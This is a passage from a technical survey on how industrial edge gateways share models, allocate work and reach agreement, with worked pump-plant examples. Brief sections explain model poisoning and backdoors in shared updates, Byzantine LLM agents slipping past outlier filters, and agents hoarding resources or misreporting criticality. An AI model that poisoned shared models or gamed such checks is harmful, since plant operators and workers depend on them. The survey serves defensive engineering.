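| With neighbours, no stored examples | 62.7% | −10.5 points |
| Alone, with stored examples | 63.4% | −1.6 points |
| With neighbours and stored examples | 68.6% | −0.3 points |

When the devices kept no past examples, those that cooperated learned each task better but then forgot more of it. With stored examples, cooperation increased accuracy by about five points and nearly eliminated forgetting. It also saved storage. Devices that cooperated and kept 8 percent of past examples reached 67.3 percent accuracy, compared with 64.2 percent for devices that worked alone and kept 40 percent. Each device stores different examples, so their combined models draw on a more varied sample of the past.

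These accuracies are modest, since guessing would be right half the time. The setting was also easier than a plant, because all the devices changed tasks at the same moment and the algorithm was given the time of the change. At the pump plant, only four of the twelve devices change. The method has no step for grouping devices, so it would pull all twelve models towards a compromise. It is a well-analysed way to average models and retain earlier learning, but an industrial fleet would also need drift detection, grouping and a source of labels.

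### Copying a finished model

Two machines that really are alike may not need joint training. Albaiz and Amsaad (2026), in *K-Means Based TinyML Anomaly Detection and Distributed Model Reuse*, had one microcontroller learn how a mini-fridge normally uses electricity. It sorted readings into three clusters by five measurements, such as the current and how long the compressor had been running. It reported an anomaly whenever a reading was too far from the nearest cluster's centre. The microcontroller saved the model as a short text file, and a second board of the same type loaded the file from a memory card and used the model without training.

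The model consists of about 26 numbers: three cluster centres with five values each, the mean and standard deviation of each measurement, and an alarm threshold. Training took 59 seconds, so copying the model file saved little computation. The greater benefit would be avoiding the wait for data, since the training set covered about a fifth of a 14-day recording, or nearly three days.

The second board flagged the same anomalies as the first. But the evaluation covered only one fridge, so this shows that the file arrived intact, not that the model works on another machine. A fridge in a warmer room would run its compressor for longer, and the copied model might flag that as a fault. An industrial fleet would need a test on each new machine and a secure way to send the file. In the experiment, the receiving board checked only that the file had the right number of values and that they fell within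 set ranges.

### Poisoned updates and robust averaging

Sharing a model spreads one gateway's errors to the others along with what it has learned. A gateway may send bad parameters because its sensor is loose or a technician entered the wrong labels. An attacker who controls a gateway can also send bad parameters deliberately, which is called poisoning. Engineers call wrong or inconsistent messages Byzantine faults, whatever the cause, including when a gateway sends different versions of a message to different neighbours.

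A plain average gives no protection, because a single gateway can shift it to any value by sending the right number. Suppose all twelve pumps still have their old seals, and eleven honest gateways have borders that average 5.0. If the twelfth sends 29, the average becomes (11 × 5 + 29)/12 = 7, and the classifiers miss about half of the readings from worn bearings. In federated averaging, a gateway can also increase its weight by overstating the number of examples it used.

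In this example, a range check would reject 29, but neural network parameters have no such obvious limits. A careful attacker can also train a model that works normally except on inputs with one chosen pattern. Tests on ordinary data would not reveal this weakness, which is called a backdoor.

Robust averaging limits the influence of extreme values. One common rule, the trimmed mean, sorts the values of each parameter, discards the b highest and the b lowest, and averages the rest. Suppose the honest gateways send 4.7, 4.8, 4.9, 4.9, 5.0, 5.0, 5.0, 5.1, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3, and the faulty one sends 29. With b = 1, the rule discards 4.7 and 29. The remaining ten values average 5.03, close to the honest average of 5.0. As long as no more than b devices are faulty, the result lies within the range of the honest values.

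Now suppose that the twelfth gateway is honest and sends 8 because its pump has a new seal. The rule discards 4.7 and 8 and returns 5.03 again. It treats an honest device in new conditions the same as a malicious one because it uses only the distance from the other values.

The problem gets worse with four new seals. If b is set to 4 to guard against four faulty gateways, the rule discards the four lowest values and all four values near 8, which are the most accurate information about the new seals. This sets the border to about 5. Healthy pumps with new seals average 6, so this border gives false alarms for 84 percent of their readings, compared with 50 percent for a plain average.

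Grouping the gateways first reduces this conflict, but it leaves fewer devices to offset a faulty one. Within the group of four, the trimmed mean with b = 1 discards 7.4 and 8.9 and returns 7.85, a good result. It tolerates one faulty gateway but not two. An attacker might also fake the signs of drift to join a small group. The evaluations of ECCO, DriftGuard and C2FL do not include such an attack.

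Each gateway runs an acceptance test before it installs a new version, and this test does not depend on the majority. It would catch the border of 7 on an unchanged pump and the border of 5 on a pump with a new seal, but it would probably miss a backdoor.

### Traffic, late updates and different hardware

A classifier with 50,000 parameters takes up 200 KB at four bytes each. In a ring of twelve gateways, one that sends its model to both neighbours for 50 rounds transmits 20 MB. That takes less than two seconds on a wired network at 100 megabits a second. If all twelve shared one low-power radio channel at 250 kilobits a second, their combined transmissions would take over two hours. Gateways can reduce the traffic by sending one byte per parameter instead of four or by training for longer between rounds, though longer training lets the models drift further apart.

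Sharing data may use no more network traffic than sharing models. A month of vibration summaries takes up 17 MB per pump, slightly less than those 50 rounds. If one company owns all the pumps and permits it, the gateways could send their labelled summaries to one elected gateway, which would train the model for the group. This would avoid many of the difficulties of averaging. Exchanging models makes more sense between companies that won't share their data, or when the data are much larger than the model.

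Some updates arrive late because a gateway is slow or loses its connection. Waiting for them slows every device to the speed of the slowest, but continuing without them means they will be based on an old version when they arrive and may undo recent progress. A common compromise is to give older updates less weight. For example, with a weight of 1/(1 + age), an update that is four versions old counts one fifth as much as a new one. In C2FL, the limit of 0.3 on the weight of the group's model also reduces the effect of a group model that arrives late.

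Devices with different hardware may be unable to average their models, because averaging requires the same number of parameters in the same arrangement. A sensor whose model has 5,000 parameters cannot average with a gateway whose model has 50,000. Neural networks should also start from a common version, because two networks trained separately can store the same skill in different parameters. Devices with different models can instead compare their answers on a common set of readings and train on those answers, although this also spreads shared mistakes.

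Albaiz and Amsaad used identical sensors on both boards. If the second board's sensor had read 10 percent higher, the means and standard deviations stored on the first board would have been wrong for the second.

### What an update can reveal

Keeping data on the device does not guarantee privacy. Each row of a layer's gradient, ΔXᵀ, is the input X multiplied by one number from Δ, and the gradient of the biases is Δ itself. Suppose a gateway trains on a single reading, (0.2, 0.9, 0.4), and the first number in Δ is 0.5. The first row of the gradient is then (0.10, 0.45, 0.20), and the first bias gradient is 0.5. Anyone who receives both can recover the reading exactly by dividing the row by the bias gradient.

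Averaging over many readings and taking many training steps make this much harder, but an attacker may still recover typical inputs or tell whether a particular recording was in the training data. A competitor might learn from a pump's vibration when the plant runs and how hard. DriftGuard's summaries of gate settings also reveal information, since the server uses them to identify devices that operate in similar conditions.

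Devices can protect individual readings by adding random noise to each update, but this makes the model less accurate. Secure aggregation instead hides each device's values and reveals only their sum. For example, gateways A and B share the secret number 5. A adds it to its border of 7.4 and sends 12.4, while B subtracts it from 8.0 and sends 3.0. The sum is still 15.4, but neither message shows the true border. This basic form doesn't work with the trimmed mean, which has to compare individual values to find the extreme ones. More complex encryption can combine the two, but it requires extra computation and messages.

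## Dividing work and agreeing on actions

Besides joint retraining, a gateway may need to train a model for the others, store old recordings of worn bearings or host the language model that helps with diagnosis. Without a central server, the gateways must divide this work among themselves. They must also agree on actions that affect the whole group, even when some gateways have crashed or lost their connections.

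### Announcing a task and taking bids

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, described the classic method, in which a device with a task advertises it and other devices bid for the work. Suppose the gateway on pump 3 has new labels but is too busy to retrain its classifier:

1. Announce. Gateway 3 broadcasts a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet (say, 1 gigabyte of free memory), the details each bid must contain and a deadline for bids.
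2. Bid. Each idle gateway that meets the conditions ranks the announcements it has received and bids on the most suitable one. Gateway 5 offers to finish by 16:00 and gateway 9 by 15:00.
3. Award. Gateway 3 gives the contract to gateway 9 and sends it the training data.
4. Report. Gateway 9 trains the model and returns it. Gateway 3 monitors the work and processes the result.

Gateway 3 manages only this task, and gateway 9 could split its job and announce the parts in the same way. No device has a permanent special role, but a manager that crashes can leave its own task unfinished.

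Smith notes that a late bid does little harm, since at worst the manager picks a less suitable contractor. A lost award causes more trouble, because gateway 3 would wait for a model that no gateway is training. Gateway 3 can set a time limit and award the task again when it expires. If gateway 9 was only slow, two gateways then do the same job. Duplicate training only wastes some electricity, but a task such as "open the valve by another 10 percent" must not run twice.

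The protocol assumes that the devices cooperate and does not check whether bids are true. If a supplier earned money for each task, its gateways could bid for everything and then complete only the most profitable work. In 1995 Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed an extension in which a contractor that backs out pays a penalty fixed in advance. A plant can also compare each gateway's promised and actual finishing times and adjust its later bids, which corrects honest mistakes too.

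### A shared priority score

Bidding places one task at a time, but several programs on an overloaded gateway may need protection at once. *Infrastructure-Aware Runtime Protection of Co-Deployed AI Services at the Industrial Edge* (Sathyavageeswaran, Nath and colleagues, 2026) points out that such programs rarely crash. They keep producing answers, but from old data or with less accuracy, so ordinary monitoring detects nothing wrong. The paper proposes a Runtime Criticality Score to rank the programs by how urgently they need protection.

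The score is a weighted sum of six values between 0 and 1:

score = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₆d₆

The table applies it to a vibration classifier and a leak-detection camera program running on the same gateway. All the numbers are invented.

| What the value measures | Vibration classifier | Leak camera | Weight in network delay | Weight in overheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm from a bad output | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
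| Drift in the quality of the model's answers | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Age of the input data, compared with the permitted age | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Recent overload on the gateway | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Directness of the link to an actuator | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Protective options the gateway has used up | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

During a network delay, the classifier scores 0.695 and the camera 0.425, so the gateway protects the classifier first. With the weights for overheating, the camera scores higher, at 0.555 to the classifier's 0.52.

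A third set of weights covers memory pressure. The gateway infers which kind of stress it is under from network latency, processor temperature and the number of waiting messages. Suppose all three kinds are equally likely beforehand, and the measurements are four times as likely under network delay as under overheating and practically impossible under memory pressure. Bayes' rule then gives 80 percent for network delay and 20 percent for overheating. The gateway mixes the weights in those proportions, so the weight for old data becomes 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.30. The classifier then scores 0.66 and the camera 0.451. Engineers estimate the sets of weights once, in a short calibration run, and the sets then stay fixed.

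The gateway takes stronger measures as a program's score rises. At a low threshold it reserves processor time for the program, and at a higher one it notifies the operator. Above the highest threshold, it may suspend less important programs, switch the endangered program to a reduced but safe mode or move it to another device. The thresholds differ between programs that drive actuators, programs that influence the process indirectly and programs that only give advice.

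Smith had already objected that ranking tasks by a single number assumes that all devices agree on what is important and that one dimension can express it. If one company owns the plant, its engineers can set a common scale. Equipment from several suppliers is harder to rank, because each supplier declares how much harm its program could cause and how old its data may be. The camera's supplier could declare the greatest possible harm and an age limit so strict that every image counts as out of date. During a network delay, this would raise the camera's score from 0.425 to 0.785, above the classifier's. Sathyavageeswaran and colleagues acknowledge that the system relies on agents to report honestly, and that defending against false reports is hard.

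### Choosing a new host

If a gateway can no longer protect its programs, the program with the highest score moves first. The system calculates a projected score for each possible new host by keeping the values for harm, answer quality and data age and recalculating the other three. The program then moves to the host with the highest projected score.

This rule can choose the worse host. Suppose the classifier could move to either of two gateways during a network delay. The three values that stay the same contribute 0.475 to its score.

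| | Quiet gateway | Busy gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Recent overload | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Directness of the link to an actuator | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Protective options used up | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Projected score | 0.615 | 0.775 |

The busy gateway is selected because overload and a lack of protective options both raise its score. A high score is a good reason to move a program off a gateway, so it is a poor basis for choosing the program's new host. The paper also requires the new host's score to exceed the migration threshold. If that threshold were 0.7 and only the quiet gateway were available, the classifier would not move.

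The sixth value is defined somewhat ambiguously. If it measured the remaining options, the two gateways would tie at 0.695, and the paper's tie-break would select the quiet one. But the rule would still prefer the busier of two gateways with equal options. A better rule would first exclude hosts without enough capacity or a short enough path to the actuator, then choose the host with the least overload and the most protective options. It should also estimate how fresh the data would be on the new host, since old data may be the reason for the move.

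Sathyavageeswaran and colleagues report no hardware evaluation. A simple trial with one busy and one idle device would probably have exposed the problem.

### Paying for resources

Prices are another way to allocate scarce computing time. In *Agentic Edge Intelligence*, Lovén, Farahani and colleagues (2025) expect agents to trade computing power, data and models through auctions and direct contracts, often making each decision in less than a second. In one example, an industrial maintenance agent rents graphics processors from a nearby device during a busy period. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not test such a market.

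The auction rules determine whether gateways benefit from bidding honestly. Suppose an hour on the plant server is worth 9 credits to gateway A and 6 to gateway B. If the winner pays its own bid, A should bid just above its guess at B's offer. If the winner instead pays the second-highest bid, A wins and pays B's bid of 6 whether it bids 7 or 9, so it gains nothing by bidding below its true value. B gains nothing by exaggerating either, because if it won with a bid of 10, it would pay 9 for an hour worth 6 to it.

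This result holds for a single item and bidders that do not collude. Lovén and colleagues warn that agents may hoard resources or exploit the pricing, and they call for rules that make manipulation unprofitable. They also want safety-critical tasks to take priority. A market alone would not ensure this, because a well-funded scheduling agent could outbid the gateway of a pump with a failing bearing. A plant with one owner can usually set priorities directly, so markets make more sense where several companies share equipment.

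### Replacing a failed coordinator

Each device keeps a record of its peers' health, spare capacity and eligibility to coordinate the scoring system. If the coordinator fails or becomes unreachable, any eligible peer can take over, using the record and the current scores. The paper gives no procedure for choosing the successor or confirming that the old coordinator has failed.

A gateway that stops receiving messages can't detect whether the coordinator has crashed, is slow or is on the other side of a broken cable. If the cable is broken, the old coordinator is still working, and replacing it may leave the plant with two coordinators that send contradictory commands.

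Raft, an agreement protocol that Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout published in 2014, prevents this with majority votes and numbered terms. A candidate needs votes from more than half of the devices, and each device votes only once per term. Two of the twelve gateways cannot both win term 8, because any two groups of seven share at least two members. When the coordinator from term 7 reconnects, the other gateways reject its orders as out of date. The PLCs, or the interfaces in front of them, must also check the term number. Otherwise, a coordinator cut off from the other gateways could still send commands to the pumps.

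### Quorums and broken connections

Raft copes with crashes and lost connections but not with Byzantine faults. A faulty gateway might vote for both candidates, for example.

The overlap between quorums determines how many such faults a group can tolerate. In a group of n devices, any two quorums of q devices share at least 2q − n members. With 12 gateways and a quorum of 7, the overlap can be as small as two. That is enough if gateways only crash, since either shared member can report the earlier decision. If up to three gateways may be Byzantine, both shared members could be faulty and help the group approve two contradictory decisions. A quorum of 8 guarantees an overlap of at least four gateways, so at least one of them is honest. The nine honest gateways can still reach this quorum on their own.

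*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) gives N ≥ 3B + 1 as the general condition for exact agreement among N devices, of which B are Byzantine. Twelve gateways can therefore tolerate three Byzantine devices, but tolerating four would require at least 13 gateways. Three gateways cannot tolerate even one. If gateway C tells A to install a model and tells B to keep the old one, B's honest report to A contradicts C's message, and A cannot tell whether B or C is lying.

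The network also needs enough separate paths between devices to tolerate B Byzantine ones. Its connectivity, the smallest number of devices whose removal can split it, must be greater than 2B. A ring has a connectivity of two, so it cannot tolerate even one Byzantine device. Tolerating three requires a connectivity of at least seven. Digital signatures reduce this requirement because they let receivers detect when a device has altered a message it relays.

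Now suppose a broken cable splits the twelve gateways into groups of seven and five.

| Quorum | Faults it covers | Group of seven | Group of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Crashes and lost connections | Can act if all seven agree | Cannot act |
| 8 | Up to three Byzantine devices as well | Cannot act | Cannot act |

The higher quorum protects against gateways that send false information, but it prevents both groups from acting after this split. Under the lower quorum, the larger group can act, but one more crash would stop it. If the gateways had been split six and six, neither group could act under either quorum.

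A quorum prevents contradictory decisions but does not make a decision correct, because the gateways can all share the same error.

### When stopping is dangerous

During most of the repair loop, a group that can't reach a quorum should wait. The old classifiers stay in service and keep raising false alarms until someone repairs the cable.

Waiting is more dangerous if the equipment needs attention. Suppose the pumps cool a chemical reactor, and one fails during the split. If the reactor warms by 2 degrees a minute and can safely warm by 20 degrees, the plant has ten minutes to start a standby pump. Repairing the cable could take longer. But if both groups acted without a quorum, each might start a standby pump, and together they might overload the power supply.

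Engineers therefore have to decide in advance which actions require a vote and what happens if no vote takes place. Installing a classifier can wait for the group's vote. Starting the standby pump should depend on a local temperature or pressure measurement, and the PLC should allow only one pump to start at a time. Even slowing a pump needs this kind of analysis, because it protects a worn bearing but reduces cooling.

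The group can also issue permissions that expire. For example, it might let gateway 3 control the standby pump for ten minutes. If gateway 3 loses its connection, the other gateways can reassign control after the permission expires, provided that the gateways' clocks are synchronized closely enough.

### Agreement between language models

Raft and similar protocols follow fixed rules, whereas groups of language-model agents often try to agree through conversation. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and Pan (2025) collected more than 1,600 records of agents' work from seven software frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents and inadequate checking of results. The records predate the current generation of models, but later experiments have found similar problems.

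In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents a seemingly trivial task. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50, and the group had 50 rounds to agree on one of the starting numbers. No agent preferred any particular number. With no faulty agents, groups succeeded in only 41.6 percent of 600 runs. Groups using a model with 14 billion parameters succeeded in 67.4 percent of runs, and those using a model with 8 billion in 15.8 percent. Groups of 16 did worse than groups of 4.

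Most unsuccessful groups ran out of time rather than settling on a wrong value. Merely warning the larger model that faulty agents might be present reduced its success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 percent. When Berdoz and colleagues added real Byzantine agents, even fewer groups agreed. They tested only one strategy for the Byzantine agents, and these agents could not send different messages to different peers.

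A fixed program would have solved the version without faulty agents in a single exchange, for instance by having every agent adopt the lowest number proposed. Anand and Pappas tested a related idea on a similar game, using a model with three billion parameters. Before each round, a program removed the highest and lowest proposals, as in the trimmed mean. With two Byzantine agents, all the filtered runs succeeded, compared with between zero and eight out of ten unfiltered runs, depending on the randomness setting. The Byzantine agents pushed towards extreme values, which the filter is designed to remove. Anand and Pappas caution that an attacker could evade the filter by proposing values within the honest range.

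Agents also have trouble combining information. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided the data for 30 computing tasks among 2 to 100 agents. The simplest tasks included finding the largest number, and the hardest included sorting all the numbers. The best of three models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average success rate of 36.9 percent. On the simplest tasks, it scored 88 percent for partial correctness but only 62 percent for complete answers. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents often exchanged enough information but failed to combine it correctly. Success on the hardest tasks fell to zero in groups of 50 or more agents.

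Adding agents to a group can increase the total work completed while making each agent less efficient. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), doubling a group from 10 to 20 agents increased the number of completed tasks for most models. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency score fell from 99.8 to 73.2 percent, and o3-mini's fell from 95.4 to 46.8 percent.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines the causes of 3,211 failed discussions. The agents failed to correct mistakes in 94.9 percent of them, but this is nearly inevitable when a discussion ends with a wrong answer. The comparison with 500 successful discussions is more informative. Reasoning errors occurred in 35 percent of discussions in both groups, but the agents agreed before properly examining the evidence in 71 percent of failed discussions and 20 percent of successful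 ones.

On two sets of questions that required several facts, letting agents look up information reduced failures from 74.6 to 36.4 percent. Increasing the group from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

Some studies have found reliable agreement in much larger groups. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), agents chose between equally good options. Groups of 50 always reached full agreement with some models and never with others. The agents tended to follow the majority, which is useful for choosing a coordinator from equally suitable gateways but risky in diagnosis, where the majority may be wrong. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that interaction can create biases that the individual models do not have.

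These failure rates don't apply to a fixed protocol such as Raft, which counts votes without any discussion. The games and quiz questions also differ from plant decisions, where gateways have sensor readings and engineers can restrict the choices. The results are still relevant to proposals that language models put to a vote. Many of the tested models were small enough to run on a gateway or plant server, so the results are probably a better guide to local agents than to the largest cloud models.

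A plant can let language models suggest a diagnosis or plan and leave the voting to a fixed program. Language models may also help design that program. In *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026), coding agents search for new agreement protocols. Engineers could test or formally verify such a protocol before installing it, but they can't do this with a conversation that takes place during an outage.

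### What message standards leave open

Agents from different suppliers need a common message format. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. A server lists its tools and the inputs each one accepts, and returns the results of calls. An agent could use MCP to query the historian. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, connects agents to one another. Each agent publishes a card with its skills and address, and other agents can send it tasks and track whether each task is in progress, complete or failed.

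Similar standards existed long before language models. FIPA (2002), an international standards body for agents, specified how one agent asks another to perform an action. The recipient refuses or agrees, and after agreeing it must report failure or completion. The standard explicitly does not cover the effects of cancelling an action, messages that arrive at unpredictable times, or exchanges that end abnormally. All of these can happen when a connection fails at a plant.

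Two agents that share a format can still use the same word for different quantities, which is the problem of meaning that Usländer described. Sathyavageeswaran and colleagues base their registration format on MCP and describe its declarations as checkable. Software can check that a declared harm value lies between 0 and 1, but someone who knows the equipment has to judge whether 0.6 is right.

MCP and A2A can work with login systems that identify the sender and control access to an interface, but the plant must still define which actions each agent may take, such as whether gateway 3 may slow pump 7, and under what conditions. *Building the Blueprint for Agentic AI at the Edge* (Tsou, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation project that aims to combine MCP with identity checks, audit records and trust boundaries between agents. In July 2026 the project was still building its first reference version,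 and partner trials were due to follow.

Neither MCP nor A2A guarantees that a message arrives by a certain time. If gateway 3 requests a lower speed at 14:05 and the message arrives at 14:09, the pump may already be back to normal or may have stopped. A command should include an expiry time and the pump state it was based on, so that the receiving gateway can reject it if the time has passed or the state has changed.

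## How separate corrections can destabilise a plant

An expiry time stops a gateway from acting on an old command, but it doesn't help when twelve gateways all act on the same fresh measurement. Their combined correction may be far too large even if each one is the right size for a gateway acting alone.

### Twelve corrections to one error

Suppose the twelve pumps feed one pipe, and the pressure in it is 1 bar too low. Each gateway measures the shortfall and speeds up its pump by enough to remove a fraction g of it. If n gateways do this at the same moment, then

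new error = old error × (1 − ng)

The table uses g = 0.2, so each gateway tries to correct a fifth of the error.

| Gateways acting at once | Error multiplied each round by | Size of the error after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.41 bar |
| 5 | 0 | None |
| 9 | −0.8 | 0.41 bar |
| 10 | −1 | 1 bar |
| 12 | −1.4 | 3.84 bar |

Twelve gateways turn a shortfall of 1 bar into an excess of 1.4 bar. All twelve then slow their pumps, and the pressure ends up 1.96 bar too low. The error shrinks only while ng is below 2, which here allows at most nine gateways. In a real plant, the PLCs' speed limits would stop the error from growing, but the pumps would keep swinging between their highest and lowest permitted speeds.

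Testing a single pump would not reveal the problem, because one gateway alone brings the pressure smoothly to its target. An engineer reading the gateways' logs would also find twelve reasonable responses to the measured pressure.

### Owners, smaller steps and turns

The plant can give each variable one owner, shrink every gateway's step or let the gateways take turns.

| Arrangement | Error multiplied by | Rounds to reduce the error to 1% |
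|---|---|---|
| One owner corrects 20% | 0.8 per round | 21 |
| All twelve correct 1.67% each | 0.8 per round | 21 |
| All twelve correct 5% each | 0.4 per round | 6 |
| Twelve take turns, 20% each | 0.8 per turn | 21 |

An owner could correct more than 20 percent at a time, but its pump would then have to do the work of twelve pumps and might reach its speed limit before completing the correction. The plant also needs another agent to take over if the owner fails.

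Small steps keep all the pumps involved, but the correction slows down when fewer gateways are working. If nine of them lose their connection, the remaining three need 90 rounds at 1.67 percent each. Steps of 5 percent are much faster but leave less room for error. If each of these steps had more than 3.3 times the expected effect, the pressure would become unstable again.

Taking turns works only if each gateway waits until it can measure the effect of the previous correction. If the pressure takes a minute to settle and each turn lasts five seconds, all twelve gateways act on nearly the same reading, and the factor is close to −1.4 again.

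Process engineers have long used the first remedy. In most industrial processes, changing one input affects several measured variables, so engineers pair each variable with the input that affects it most directly, as *Comparative Studies on Decentralized Multiloop PID Controller Design Using Evolutionary Algorithms* (2013) explains. A wrong pairing can make the plant unstable. Suppose speeding up pump A by one unit raises the level in tank 1 by 1 centimetre and in tank 2 by 0.5, while speeding up pump B by one unit raises tank 1 by 0.5 and tank 2 by 1. If A's gateway controls tank 2 and speeds A up by one unit, tank 2 should rise by 0.5. But tank 1 rises too, so B's gateway, which controls tank 1, slows B by two units to compensate. This lowers tank 2 by 2, for a net change of −1.5. A's gateway detects the fall and speeds A up again, which leads to a further fall. *Distributed Estimation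 with Decentralized Control for Quadruple-Tank Process* (2023) also warns of instability from wrong pairing in a laboratory system of pumps and tanks.

### A documented case from the Australian grid

In 2018, interacting controllers at five solar farms in West Murray, a remote region of the Australian grid, made the voltage oscillate eight times a second after a nearby transmission circuit disconnected (Shah, Lu and Modi, 2024, *Identifying Potential Sub-Synchronous Oscillations Using Impedance Scan Approach*). All five farms used inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels to the grid, from one manufacturer, SMA.

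The grid operator, AEMO, cut the farms' output by half in September 2019. pv magazine's *Curtailment and queueing to end SMA helps soothe West Murray woes* (2020) puts their combined losses at 1 million dollars a day. SMA then developed new control settings. AEMO tested them and provisionally lifted the limits after more than seven months (*Constraints lifted for West Murray solar farms*, 2020).

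An SMA manager told pv magazine that the farms had received approval without detailed modelling of the whole area. SMA had an interest in blaming the approval process, but Shah and colleagues give a sound technical reason to think such modelling matters. A test of one device, with a simple circuit standing in for the network, cannot show how that device interacts with others. A scan of one farm takes two to four hours per operating condition, while a scan within a model of the wider network can take two to four days.

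The physics of these oscillations is more complicated than in the pressure example, and the inverters followed fixed programs. Agents that retrain would make such testing harder, because each new version could change the interaction.

### When actions change the training data

A gateway's action also affects what it and its neighbours later learn. Suppose the classifiers on the four pumps with new seals raise false alarms, and a rule slows each of these pumps by 20 percent until a technician has visited. The plant needs the same total flow, so the other eight pumps speed up by 10 percent. If vibration grows with the square of speed, their average healthy reading rises from 3 to 3.6 millimetres a second. The border between "healthy" and "bearing worn" is still 5, so more of their readings now look worn. If those readings cause another pump to be slowed, the rest must run even faster.

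| Pumps slowed | Speed of the others | Their average reading when healthy | Share of those readings classified as worn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.0 | 2% |
| 4 | 110% | 3.6 | 9% |
| 5 | 114% | 3.9 | 14% |
| 6 | 120% | 4.3 | 25% |
| 7 | 128% | 4.9 | 47% |
| 8 | 140% | 5.9 | 81% |

Every bearing in this example is sound. A speed limit of 110 percent in the PLCs would stop the spread, though the plant would lose some flow if a fifth pump slowed down.

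False alarms on four pumps also change the training data for the other eight. If the gateways on those eight retrain while their pumps run at 110 percent, their classifiers learn that a healthy pump averages 3.6, and their border moves to about 5.3. Once the pumps return to normal speed, these classifiers miss about 5 percent of readings from worn bearings instead of 2 percent.

Slowing a pump can also hide a real fault. A worn bearing's reading of 7 at full speed falls to 4.5, below the border, when the pump slows by 20 percent. A gateway that trained on its own answers would store these recordings as "healthy", which is another source of the pseudo-label errors described earlier. Each gateway can limit both effects by using pump speed as a classifier input and marking all data recorded during an intervention.

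Predictions that change the data on which models later train are called performative. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, worked out when a group of such learners will settle down. Let aᵢⱼ measure how strongly a change in gateway j's model disturbs the training of gateway i, and let μᵢ measure how firmly gateway i's own training objective holds its model in place. Then

Γᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ / μᵢ

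limits how far gateway i's best model can move when gateway j's moves by one unit. The spectral radius ρ of the table of these values gives the group's overall amplification. If ρ is below 1, repeated retraining leads to a single stable set of models from any starting point.

For example, if each of the twelve gateways can shift every other gateway's model by 0.08, ρ is 11 × 0.08 = 0.88 and retraining settles. At 0.10, ρ is 1.1 and retraining is no longer guaranteed to settle. The limit also depends on which gateways influence which. If each gateway influences only the next one in a ring, retraining settles for any influence below 1. An earlier test that combines all the influences into one number could certify the ring only up to 0.29.

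A plant with ρ above 1 will not necessarily fail. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove only that in some such systems, learners with local information keep accumulating avoidable losses over a limited period. Their guarantee also assumes a well-behaved loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks generally lack. Engineers would have to estimate 132 influences between the gateways, and some of these influences would change with the season. The result is therefore more useful for comparing designs than for certifying a plant.

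The size of each update also matters. Piliouras and Yu (2022) proved in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* that a system of several agents predicting the same outcome can go from stable to unstable, and even chaotic, if the agents update their models too aggressively.

### How a worn bearing becomes normal

Gradual retraining can hide a fault even when a gateway has no neighbours. After a change in operating conditions, *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends suspending anomaly decisions and retraining the detector on data from the "new normal". This is sensible after a planned change of speed but dangerous if the change is a developing fault, because the detector is switched off while it is retrained to treat the fault as normal.

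Some systems retrain at regular intervals on a fixed window of recent samples, without checking whether anything has changed. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) calls this blind adaptation. Suppose a pump's average vibration rises by 0.1 millimetres a second each week, from 3 to 7 over 40 weeks, by which time the bearing is fully worn. A detector raises an alarm when the week's average is 2 millimetres a second above what it has learned as normal.

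| How the detector learns what is normal | Alarm |
|---|---|
| Never retrained | Week 20 |
| Retrained weekly on all data since the start | Week 39 |
| Retrained weekly on the last four weeks | Never |
| The same, but normal may move by at most 0.5 in total | Week 25 |

With a four-week window, the latest reading is never more than 0.25 above the learned average. The detector would raise an alarm only if vibration rose by more than 0.8 a week. Each update moves the average by 0.1, so a check that compares each version only with the previous one would accept every update. The cap therefore has to apply to the total change since the last inspection rather than to each update.

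Slow faults are also harder to detect. *Degradation Prediction of Semiconductor Lasers using Conditional Variational Autoencoder* (2022) points out that gradual degradation resembles normal data more closely than sudden degradation does, so an autoencoder should give it a smaller error.

A frozen reference model, which the gateway never retrains between inspections, records what healthy operation looked like. In *Autoencoder-based Condition Monitoring and Anomaly Detection Method for Rotating Machines* (2021), researchers trained an autoencoder on recordings of healthy bearings and then applied it as the bearings ran to failure. Its anomaly score crossed the threshold and kept rising as the bearings wore. *ADEPOS* (2018) describes a similar detector for edge devices, trained early in a machine's life, when the machine should be healthy. If fitters had installed a bearing badly, however, the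 reference would include that fault.

A frozen reference also raises false alarms after every legitimate change, such as the new seals. The gateway should reset it only after a technician has inspected the bearing, because a reset based on the readings alone would bring back the original problem. The cap can also block legitimate changes. Pumps with new seals need their border moved by 3, from 5 to 8, which exceeds a cap of 0.5, so the gateway has to request an inspection first.

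Capping changes to a neural network's parameters would do little to limit changes in its answers, because a small change in some parameters can alter many answers. Engineers could instead test each new version on a fixed set of recordings and limit how many of its answers may differ from those of the last approved version.

Physical limits provide a final check that does not depend on any model. An alarm fixed at 6 millimetres a second would sound in week 30 no matter how often the gateway had retrained. Such an alarm does not replace a separate emergency shutdown.

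### Cascades and common causes

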